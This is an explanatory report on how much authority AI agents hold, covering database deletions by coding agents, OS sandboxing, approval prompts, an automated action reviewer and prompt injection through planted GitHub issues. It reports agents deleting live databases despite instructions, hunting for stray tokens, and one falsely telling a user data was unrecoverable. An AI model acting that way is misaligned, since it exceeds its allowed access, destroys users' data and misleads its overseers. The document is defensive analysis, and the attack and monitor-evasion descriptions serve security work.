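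An agent that requests all invoices might get a dozen rows with the first key and a customer's login, but the same request with the service_role key returns every invoice the company has ever issued. Both requests succeed, so the agent gets no signal that the second has returned other people's data. If the agent's query leaves out the condition limiting it to one customer, row-level security makes the mistake harmless with the first key, but with the service_role key it causes a data breach.

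A program with the service_role key can read, change and delete every row through Supabase's web API, but the API has no standard request for removing a whole table. A program can remove a table if it has a connection string (the database's address, a user name and a password) for an account that owns the table. Row-level security doesn't prevent this, because it only controls access to rows.

### A support agent for 500 customers

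A hypothetical software company has 500 customer accounts. Each account has four resources: contact details, support tickets, invoices and a subscription. The company's system offers four operations on each resource: read, create, change and delete. It also has 20 organisation-wide settings, which an administrator can read or change.

When a customer writes in, the company could issue the support agent a token for that customer's account alone. The token would let the agent read all four resources and change the tickets, a total of five operation-resource pairs. A superadmin key would give the agent 8,040 pairs, about 1,600 times as many.

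| Credential | Calculation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Per-customer token | 4 reads + 1 change | 5 |
| Full authority over one account | 4 operations × 4 resources | 16 |
| The same five permissions on every account | 5 × 500 | 2,500 |
| Read-only key for every account | 4 × 500 | 2,000 |
| Superadmin key | (4 × 4 × 500) + (2 × 20) | 8,040 |

Most of the increase comes from the number of accounts. Extending the five permissions to every customer multiplies the pairs by 500, while adding the other 11 operations on each account about triples them. But an owner who fears deletion more than disclosure might prefer the read-only key with its 2,000 pairs to full authority over one account with 16 pairs.

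Suppose customer 112 asks why a bill has gone up, and the model mistakenly writes 121 in its request for the invoices. The service refuses the request if the agent is using the per-customer token, and the agent can correct the number. With the superadmin key, the service returns customer 121's invoices, and the agent may send them to customer 112.

If the agent helps 80 customers in a day, its tokens cover 400 pairs in total, but it never holds more than five at once if each token expires before the next customer's turn. The agent should also start a new conversation for each customer, because what the model has already read stays in the conversation after the token expires.

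The conventional program that issues these tokens still needs authority over all 500 accounts, but it does one job and never reads customers' messages. That makes it much easier to test than a model that chooses its own actions.

### How much granted authority goes unused

Parkinson and colleagues cite both the 99.8% figure for GitHub workflows and a finding that the accounts of people and programs used only 1% of their permissions in one vendor's cloud data. The original studies support narrower conclusions than these figures suggest.

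The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, based on more than 500 risk assessments covering Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud services. More than half of the identities were super admins, which had every permission on every resource but used less than 2% of those permissions. Over 40% of these super admins were programs, scripts or virtual machines rather than people.

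These services offered more than 40,000 different permissions, so even a very busy super admin who used 400 of them would count as using only 1%. Because more than half of the identities were super admins, the average was bound to be low. Inactive accounts lowered it further, since over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. Some unused permissions may still be necessary, such as those for restoring a backup after a disaster. The number of super admins is therefore better evidence of excess access than the 1% figure.

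Microsoft was selling a product to find and remove unused permissions, and its assessments were not a random sample of companies. But other figures also suggest that most permissions go unused. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) found that 2% of permissions were used in 2023. The security company Permiso, which Dark Reading cites, found that users and roles used 5.3% of their permissions in 2022.

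*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories. At the time, GitHub gave every workflow permission to write to its repository by default. Developers could change this by adding a permissions field to the workflow's file, but only about 900 workflows, or 0.2%, had one. The researchers counted the other 99.8% as overprivileged.

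The study did not measure whether each workflow needed to write. The researchers reasoned that most such automation only has to read code, test it and deliver the result somewhere else. That is plausible in general, but they found their repositories by looking for events that workflows had caused on GitHub, such as comments or code changes, which probably favoured workflows that do write. The study does establish that almost nobody changed a generous default. Even among the 900 workflows with the field, only 62% had read-only access.

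None of these studies covers AI agents, for which an unused permission may be more dangerous. A conventional script does what its code specifies, so its surplus permissions usually stay unused unless an attacker exploits them or the code has a bug. An agent chooses its actions as it works and may use a permission nobody expected it to need, as happened in three accidents between July 2025 and July 2026.

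### Replit, July 2025

Replit runs an online platform where an AI agent builds and operates apps from a user's descriptions. Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app there. According to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had asked the agent for a front end, the part users see, for a database of business contacts. He then declared a freeze, which Fortune (2025) describes as a measure to prevent any change to the live system.

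The agent deleted the database anyway, running destructive commands after its queries came back empty. SaaStr reports losing 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Replit's platform connected the agent to the app's database without Lemkin giving it a key. The platform used the same database for development and live data, which SaaStr admits its team never imagined. The connection let the agent delete anything in the database. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, which Lemkin had repeated eleven times in capital letters, and the platform could not enforce it.

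The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which SaaStr says nearly prevented the recovery. The records were eventually recovered. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin put the loss in perspective, saying that the data was real but the app was a demonstration, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work.

A separate development database would have prevented the deletion. Within 72 hours, Replit announced that it would automatically separate development and production databases and restrict the agent to the development database by default. A read-only connection during the freeze would also have protected the data, though not the app's code. Replit promised a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything, but SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

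Separating the production and development databases made some work slower. In a forum thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a Replit user accepts the reasons for the split but finds it annoying for an app that changes constantly, and asks for the old arrangement back. Another user suggests connecting the live app to the development database, which would recreate the conditions of Lemkin's accident.

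### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, which developers use for testing. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the volume with a single request to Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database along with the volume's backups.

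Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line program, and did not know that it could also delete storage. By Crane's account, the agent deleted the database and its backups in one step, because Railway kept both in the same volume. A safeguard that watched for a separate attack on the backups would therefore have had nothing to detect. Some later accounts get these details wrong. Tom Smith, for example, writes that the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud service, deleted the database, and then went looking for the backups.

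Crane says every Railway token carried unlimited authority. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, but Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and the easiest path gave Crane more access than the work required.

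A narrower token of this kind might not have saved the database. The limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where these tokens work, not which operations they permit. If Crane had needed to manage domains in the production environment, a token for that environment might still have been able to delete its storage. Railway offered finer permissions through OAuth, but designed them for outside apps. A token that could change only domains would have stopped the agent, and so would keeping the token out of files the agent could read.

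On Railway's website, a user who deleted a volume had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. The agent therefore had the same authority as a person using the website, without the delay that protected that person from a mistake. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API and to the backups.

Cursor's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked, but they did not prevent the deletion. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. The token and the request are firmer evidence than this reply, which Crane treats as a confession. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, in answer to a question, and it may not describe what led to the action.

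The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the companies rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. It later recovered it, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS got everything back. Accounts of the incident that rely only on Crane's post therefore overstate the permanent loss.

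### The Supabase deletion, July 2026

On July 28, 2026, a developer trying out Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code lost the database of a personal website within about ten minutes. The developer wrote about it on Reddit, but most of the detail comes from second-hand reports. The fullest is Antipov's (2026) Russian article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"). Its title is reportedly what the agent wrote to the developer.

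The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, had permission to read the site's code, run commands, and fix problems in the database's contents and schema (the definition of its tables). The developer had connected the agent directly to the live Supabase database, so it didn't need to search for a credential.

The agent ran a Prisma command named "migrate diff", which compares two versions of a schema. For this comparison, older versions of Prisma may use a shadow database, a disposable copy in which they replay all the past changes to the schema. Madden explains that Prisma usually creates this copy itself, but many hosting companies don't allow this, so the user has to supply an address. The agent supplied the address of the live database as that of the shadow database, which Prisma empties at the start of every run without a confirmation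 prompt.

Prisma emptied the database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of instructions. This affected all 22 tables. The site lost almost 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparisons, and its users, reviews and likes. Two tables disappeared because the old instructions didn't mention them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* records that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

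The agent's job required permission to change a schema, but it could have worked on a copy. A credential that worked only on a test database would have prevented the loss, as would a read-only credential for the live database, which would still have let the agent inspect the tables. Asking the developer to approve each command might not have helped, because the command looked like a harmless comparison of two schemas. The danger lay in one address among its settings.

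Madden blames database tools more than agents for accidents like this. Older versions of Prisma suggested erasing the database when they couldn't resolve a problem. When such a tool blocks a dangerous command, its error message often includes the option that overrides the block, and agents tend to use it. Prisma 8 has no shadow database and no command to reset everything. Madden has a product to promote, but concedes that no tool can stop a program with the credentials from connecting to the database directly.

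### What case reports can't show

Similar reports involve other companies and models. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an agent that got the address and password of a live database from a settings file in its working folder. Without that file, its command would have affected only a local database. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports that the agent, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to reset an administrator's password and erased a whole Supabase database.

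An agent can also do harm without deleting anything. Lohokare told Tom Smith about an agent that had to create a sample database for testing. The agent found a key to a remote server, copied real customer data from it, and put the data where the whole team could see it. Lohokare sells protection against such accidents and did not name the company, so this is weaker evidence than Crane's account of his own business.

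*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, reports 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The three accidents are therefore not isolated, but nobody can tell from this count how often agents cause damage, because there are no published figures for how many agents hold powerful credentials or how many tasks they complete with them. The 188 cases would amount to about one for every 53 agents if 10,000 agents had been at work, and one for every 53,000 if there had been ten million.

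The number of accidents is also unknown. Companies have good reasons not to disclose a deleted database, while dramatic stories spread widely, sometimes with new errors. The entry for the Supabase accident contains three reports, which could be miscounted as three accidents.

Case reports also leave out mistakes that a narrow credential stopped. If Crane's token had covered only domains, Railway would have returned an error and Crane would have had no loss to report. The reports therefore can't show how much more often agents cause losses with administrator keys than with narrow ones, or whether agents are worse than people, who also delete live databases by mistake.

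The three accidents are better evidence of how the damage happens. In each, the credential was valid and permitted the deletion, so the database or hosting service carried it out. No attacker was involved, but credentials with broad permissions also increase the damage an attacker could do by manipulating an agent.

### Tasks that need broad access

Some jobs require authority over many accounts. An agent that checks who can read which files has to see everyone's permissions. One that responds to stolen passwords at night must be able to lock any employee's account, and may do more harm by waiting for approval than by locking the wrong one. Madden argues that managing a database is hard enough that people ought to be able to delegate it safely.

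However, few of these jobs need every operation. To list all failed payments, the support company's agent has to read 500 customers' invoices. That takes 500 pairs, about a sixteenth of what the superadmin key grants. The night-time agent has to lock accounts but not delete them, and an administrator can unlock an account in the morning. A credential can therefore cover every account and still prevent the mistakes that would be hardest to reverse.

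Authority to change permissions is harder to limit. An agent that can grant any permission to any account can usually grant itself whatever it lacks, so it may effectively have authority over everything in the organisation, even if its own list of permissions is short.

A broad key may still be reasonable for a small project. Setting up a test database and separate credentials takes time, and the owner of a hobby website may prefer to risk having to spend an evening restoring the site. This is reasonable only if the owner has a recent backup that the agent's key can't delete, which Crane believed PocketOS had.

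## Access to the operating system

The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database using a token it had found in a file. Nobody had given it the token. Any agent that can run commands, open files or control the screen may find credentials the same way.

### What an agent inherits from its user

An operating system attaches a user's identity to every program it runs. When a program tries to open a file, the operating system compares that identity with the file's permissions. If a user starts an agent, the agent's commands run under the user's identity, and the operating system handles them like commands the user typed.

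On an ordinary laptop, an agent running under the user's account can reach the user's files and many saved credentials. It usually can't reach other people's accounts or system files, which require an administrator's password. This restriction protects the operating system, which the user can reinstall, better than it protects personal files such as photographs, which the user may not be able to replace.

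An agent's tools inherit the same identity. Padilla notes that an MCP server on the user's machine runs as that user, with access to the user's files and environment settings. A server built only to fetch weather forecasts could therefore read the user's tax returns.

Agents sometimes look for more access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and, instead of asking for permission, searched environment settings and configuration files for other tokens. Saved logins can also extend an agent's reach far beyond the laptop it runs on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that tried to kill processes in about two thousand pods, which are groups of programs running on servers. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips that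 train AI models, but an automated check stopped the agent.

A permission check in one application cannot contain an agent that has access to the operating system. An email program may ask for confirmation before it empties a mailbox, but an agent that can run commands can delete the file where the program keeps the messages. An agent that controls the screen can click the confirmation button itself.

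Access to files, to a shell (the program that runs typed commands) and to the screen overlap. An agent that can only edit files can't run a program directly, but it may be able to add a line to a script that the computer runs at the next login. A shell lets an agent run programs immediately and send data over the network. Screen control also lets an agent use applications that have no command line, such as a banking page where the user is already logged in. Unless something prevents it, the agent can also open a terminal and type commands, which gives it shell access too.

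These general tools are popular because they let an agent do things nobody planned for, and agents with a command line completed far more tasks than agents with fixed tools. The controls below are meant to keep that flexibility while reducing the permissions the agent inherits.

### Separate accounts and sandboxes

The operating system can restrict an agent that has its own account. Suppose Anna creates a second account on her laptop and starts the agent from it. The operating system can then block the agent from opening Anna's files, except those in a folder she has shared with the second account. Files the agent creates belong to its account, so Anna can tell them from her own.

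But a separate account doesn't restrict network access, so the agent can still send the shared folder's contents anywhere. The account also lacks the logins that make a desktop agent useful. If Anna wants the agent to answer her email, she has to log in from the agent's account, which gives the agent her whole mailbox again. Separate accounts therefore suit an agent that works on a fixed set of files better than one that manages its user's affairs.

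A sandbox can restrict the agent more finely. On Linux, sandboxes often use namespaces, which give a program its own view of the computer's files, running programs and network connections. If the sandbox contains only Anna's project folder, a command that looks for her saved keys won't find them. A network filter can then allow the agent's connections to GitHub and block all others.

The two limits work best together. Without the network filter, the agent could send the whole project to a stranger's server. Without the file limit, it could read Anna's keys and post them in a public comment on GitHub, a site the filter allows.

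Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance. Users have to configure each new capability, and anything that requires the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. This probably explains why many people run agents without a sandbox even when one is available.

### Four open-source agents under attack

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., May 2026) compares the design of agents with that of operating systems. It treats the model as an untrusted user who may be tricked at any time. The program around the model corresponds to the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to files and hardware. Tools correspond to system calls, which ordinary programs use to request actions from the kernel.

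A kernel enforces its limits regardless of what its users try to do. Pirch and colleagues argue that agents need limits that hold in the same way, even when someone has manipulated the model. In many agents, the model's output, the tools and the file checks share one level of trust, and some limits are only written instructions to the model.

The researchers tested OpenClaw and three similar agents. OpenClaw is a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's machine and takes requests through chat apps. Users can extend all four agents with skills, which are instructions for a kind of task, sometimes bundled with programs. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and by late April 2026 the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities had more than 100 entries for it, five of them critical.

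Each agent ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the researchers reset before every test. A monitor inside the operating system recorded what the agent did to files and the network, so the results didn't depend on what the agent reported. In the 16 attacks, the attacker either sent messages from a chat account that the agent accepted or had a malicious skill installed. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

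Five of the attacks tested the sandbox. They tried to overwrite the agent's code, read its standing instructions, read its environment settings, steal a secret from the user's home folder and change the agent's configuration. The totals in the table leave out attacks that didn't apply to an agent.

| Agent | Sandbox | Network limits | Successful sandbox attacks | All successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
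| OpenClaw | None by default | None | 5 of 5 | 16 of 16 |
| IronClaw | Around tools, except those on MCP servers | List of approved addresses for sandboxed tools | 1 of 5 | 7 of 12 |
| Nanobot | Off by default, on in the test | None | 0 of 5 | 7 of 15 |
| NemoClaw | Around the whole agent | Around the whole agent | 1 of 5 | 11 of 16 |

Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container with restricted files, filtered connections and credentials stored out of the agent's reach, so comparing the two shows fairly directly what a sandbox adds. NemoClaw stopped four of the five sandbox attacks and blocked visits to arbitrary web addresses, but the other 11 attacks still worked.

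Most of those 11 took place inside the sandbox. For example, when two people share an agent, one can ask it for a secret the other told it, and this worked on all four agents. None of the agents separates the text the model reads for one tool or user from the text it reads for another. A sandbox around a tool controls which files the tool can open, but anything the tool returns goes into the same conversation as everything else.

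Network filters can fail when they cover only some of an agent's tools. IronClaw limited its sandboxed tools to a list of approved web addresses, but the attacker still got the agent to fetch an arbitrary page. Pirch and colleagues recommend applying the same network limits to browsing, commands, email and every other route out of the computer.

The totals exaggerate the danger for some users. An agent's only user doesn't have to worry about another user reading its files. Two of the "attacks" consist of asking the agent to message someone or open a web page, which many owners would want it to do.

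The choice of model also mattered more for OpenClaw than the main results suggest. Those results come from Qwen3.5, a model with public weights. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw worked, and all five sandbox attacks failed. The researchers did not rework the attacks to get past GPT-5.5's refusals, so a determined attacker might do better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, running in IronClaw, refused to reveal another user's secret, but a simple prompt injection overcame the refusal. Model refusals are useful, but they can't replace file permissions, which apply however an attacker words the request.

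### Permissions that tools declare in advance

Phone apps have to declare which sensitive features they use, such as the camera or contacts, and the user can refuse. Pirch and colleagues propose the same arrangement for agents. A weather skill would declare that it needs access to one web address, and the program around the model would reject any attempt by the agent to read email while using that skill.

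Enforcing separate permissions is harder for skills than for apps. A phone app is a program, so the operating system can identify which app made a request. A skill is mostly text, and the model reads it and then decides which tools to call. If the conversation contains a weather skill, an email skill and a web page, the software may be unable to reliably determine which of them led to a particular call. The agent could start a fresh conversation for each skill with only that skill's permissions, but it would lose some of its ability to combine skills.

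Few agents offered fine-grained control over permissions by May 2026. IronClaw had four broad permissions for its sandboxed tools, such as reading workspace files and calling other tools. Pirch and colleagues also expect users to tire of permission requests and grant too much access, as many do on phones.

### Approval prompts

With an approval prompt, the agent pauses and asks the user for permission to take an action. Claude Code originally did this by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%.

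Users who approve nearly every request may still be reading them carefully. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests more closely than others. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom Anthropic recruited through a research company. They did a coding task in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

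The testers had none of their own data at risk, so people working on their own projects might be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts. But the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the drop during longer sessions, which fits the usual account of approval fatigue, where people stop reading requests after many harmless ones.

Many users had already turned off most of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed programming languages such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can run any other command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed.

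### An automated reviewer

Anthropic's auto mode replaces the prompts with another model that reviews some of the agent's actions. Tools that only read files or search text run without review, and so do edits to files in the project folder, which the user can usually undo. The model reviews commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer.

The reviewer first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, it goes over the same material again with written reasoning and may reverse the decision. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore can't argue the reviewer into approving an action, and instructions hidden in a web page never reach the reviewer directly.

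When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

Anthropic measured the errors of the two stages on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by staff's agents | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
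| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode much less annoying but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

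In the later experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed, so requiring both to approve a command would have raised the total to 943, but it would have interrupted everybody.

The commands in that experiment were obviously dangerous, and auto mode does worse on unclear cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions. Many of these were edits to files that the reviewer never examines.

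Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with the testers, where both reviewers judged the same commands, because a model graded the sessions and people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work.

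### How desktop agents run by default

Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. On October 22, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on those plans within a week or so. Large companies on its Enterprise plan still had to opt in or wait for notice of the change. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review and another called Full Access.

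Auto mode changes who approves an action, but the agent still acts under its user's identity. If the reviewer approves the wrong command, the operating system will run it with access to all the user's files and credentials. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised people to keep using the feature in isolated environments, and the company still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

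Claude Code's built-in sandbox can supply that isolation. The sandbox and the reviewer guard against different mistakes. A sandbox limited to one project folder prevents the agent from deleting anything outside that folder but allows every deletion inside it. A reviewer may notice that the agent is deleting a hundred files when the user asked it to delete one.

### Agents that operate phones

Phones isolate apps more strictly than most desktop computers do. Android and iOS keep each app's private data away from other apps. An agent that orders a taxi in one app and sends the arrival time in another has to work across that separation.

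An Android user who turns on an accessibility service for an agent may let it read and operate almost every other app. These services are meant to help people with disabilities by reading the screen aloud or pressing buttons for them, but malware uses the same abilities. *Input Injection*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's catalogue of attackers' methods, calls access to accessibility features a dangerous permission and advises users to examine any app that requests it. Employers can limit the permission on work phones to a list of approved apps.

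A phone's manufacturer can also build the agent into the operating system. One example is the Doubao phone assistant from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It appeared in December 2025 on the Nubia M153, a ZTE prototype. China Daily (2025) reported that users could use voice commands to order food, compare prices or reply to WeChat messages.

The M153 gave the assistant a permission called INJECT_EVENTS, according to technical experts cited in Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*. Manufacturers normally reserve this permission for their own system components. It let the assistant read the screen and simulate touches in other companies' apps, so it could act in any app where the phone's owner had logged in.

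### How app makers responded to Doubao

Within days, WeChat was closing unexpectedly when the assistant operated it. WeChat's owner, Tencent, denied taking any specific action and suggested that existing security controls had caused the closures. Lawfare reports that Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and the payment service Alipay blocked the phone. ByteDance then restricted the assistant, including in some competitive games, where automated play would be unfair.

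ByteDance released a consumer version on September 14, 2026, with a set of rules called the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP). Developers can tell ByteDance whether the assistant may operate their apps, and can set different rules for particular pages or actions. For the first 30 days, the assistant operated only apps whose developers had agreed. When National Business Daily (2026) tested the new phone, the assistant could not carry out tasks inside WeChat, Taobao, the food delivery app Meituan or the social network Xiaohongshu.

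For a month, ByteDance had kept the assistant out of apps unless their developers consented. On October 14, it began gradually opening the remaining apps to the assistant unless their developers had refused, with the timing depending on each app's risk.

By then 151 apps had refused, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026). Counting affiliates, 65 belonged to Tencent, 23 to Alibaba, 14 to the video company Kuaishou and 11 to Meituan. The rest included apps from two large banks and the three main telephone companies. Phone owners could still use all the apps by hand.

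An official at a bank in eastern China told reporters that the bank had refused because of the safety of customers' money, possible leaks and unclear liability (FintecDaily, 2026). Screenshots of a banking app may also capture private messages on the screen, and the assistant may send the screenshots to a remote server. Unclear liability is a serious problem because a bank can't always reverse a transfer.

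Safety is unlikely to be the only reason for the refusals, since the list also includes the chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi, which compete with Doubao. *150多款App拒绝“豆包手机”，智能体争夺超级应用，从抢流量转向谈合作* (母, 2026) found that many companies accept AI in principle but fear losing their visitors to the assistant.

SAEP depends on ByteDance to honour the refusals. It also doesn't bind other companies' agents, so an app maker that wants to keep all agents out still needs its own defences. Those defences can affect people who aren't using an agent. On September 24, owners of the new Nubia phone reported that Tencent's game Honor of Kings had logged them out. ByteDance said its assistant had not performed any operations in Tencent's games, and the cause was still unconfirmed in mid-October.

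The Chinese company StepFun took a different approach with a phone that went on sale on October 13. Its assistant connects to more than 100 apps through interfaces that their developers have agreed to, including MCP, and makes little use of simulated taps. The travel company Ctrip, for instance, lets it look up flights, hotels and train tickets. An interface like this can keep the assistant out of the rest of the app, but StepFun has to negotiate with each company, and neither WeChat nor Taobao was among its first partners.

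Google's App Functions are another interface of this kind, and the European Commission has ordered Google to open them to rival assistants. An assistant needs a special Android permission to find and call these functions, according to Google's developer guide, *AppFunctions 概览*. They work on Android 16 and later, though in May 2026 only selected testers could use them with Gemini.

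## When a manipulated agent holds valid credentials

An attacker can misuse an agent's credentials without stealing them, by writing a message the agent will read. The agent may then use its credentials to do what the message asks. This is the confused deputy problem again, but with an outsider giving the instructions.

### A compiler that overwrote the billing records

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records.

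One customer told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds that none works well. The compiler couldn't refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever Tymshare added one. The compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer, but couldn't specify to the operating system which to use. Tymshare added a way to choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority.

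Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer with no access to the billing records could not supply a capability for them.

### Why the service has no reason to refuse

An agent that manages someone's email is like the compiler. It holds the user's token, and it reads messages from strangers who have no access to the account. If a stranger's message tells it to forward the user's bank statements and it obeys, the stranger has used the user's authority. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which the agent follows instructions in untrusted content using the authority of the person who gave it its task.

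Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that a model receives the user's request and a stranger's message as one sequence of text. He adds that models can't reliably judge instructions by where they came from.

Capabilities would help an agent less than they would have helped the compiler. The compiler always treated a file name the same way, so Tymshare could have fixed the problem by changing how customers passed authority to it. A model chooses its actions based on everything it has read. After reading the stranger's message, it may do what the stranger wants, using any capability the user gave it.

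The email service can't easily detect that the agent has been manipulated. It checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and allows sending mail, and the token passes all three checks. A request to forward a bank statement looks the same whether the user or a stranger wanted it, because the service can't see the agent's conversation, where the request originated. The service could look for unusual behaviour, as banks do with card payments, but it would sometimes block the user's genuine requests.

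OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example of the same gap with no attacker involved. An agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a new contract.

### The GitHub demonstration

In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed how this could happen with GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can open an issue on a public repository, so they planted an issue containing instructions for an agent.

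The account's owner then asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the public repository's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories, and published it in a proposed code change that anyone could read. The proposed change revealed the owner's salary, a plan to move to South America, and details of the owner's private projects.

GitHub's server worked as designed, and the token covered every repository the agent opened. Invariant Labs says GitHub couldn't have solved the problem by patching the server. The agent's software asked for confirmation before each tool call by default, but many users choose to always allow them.

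Either limiting the token to the public repository or making it read-only would alone have prevented the leak. The agent would have had no secrets to publish if the token had covered only that repository, and a read-only token would have kept it from publishing them through GitHub.

The demonstration shows that such an attack could succeed against a leading model of the time with an ordinary request from the user. Because the researchers attacked their own account, it doesn't measure how often such attacks would succeed.

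### Three permissions that are dangerous together

Willison calls the combination behind this attack the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent that lacks any one of them can't be used to steal data in this way. Permissions that look harmless separately can therefore be dangerous together. For example, an employer might let an agent read a mailbox and later let it fetch web pages. Because a web address can contain stolen text, a malicious email could then make the agent send the mailbox's contents to an attacker's server.

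It is hard to list every way an agent can send data out. Willison points out that an agent can leak data by loading an image or by showing the user a link to click. When researchers reported such attacks on products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Slack and others, the companies usually blocked the route the data took. They can't do this for users who combine tools themselves, which MCP makes easy.

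Popular agents have all three permissions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, gives OpenClaw as an example and reports that it reached hundreds of thousands of active deployments within weeks.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a rule for developers. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

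- It can process untrusted input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

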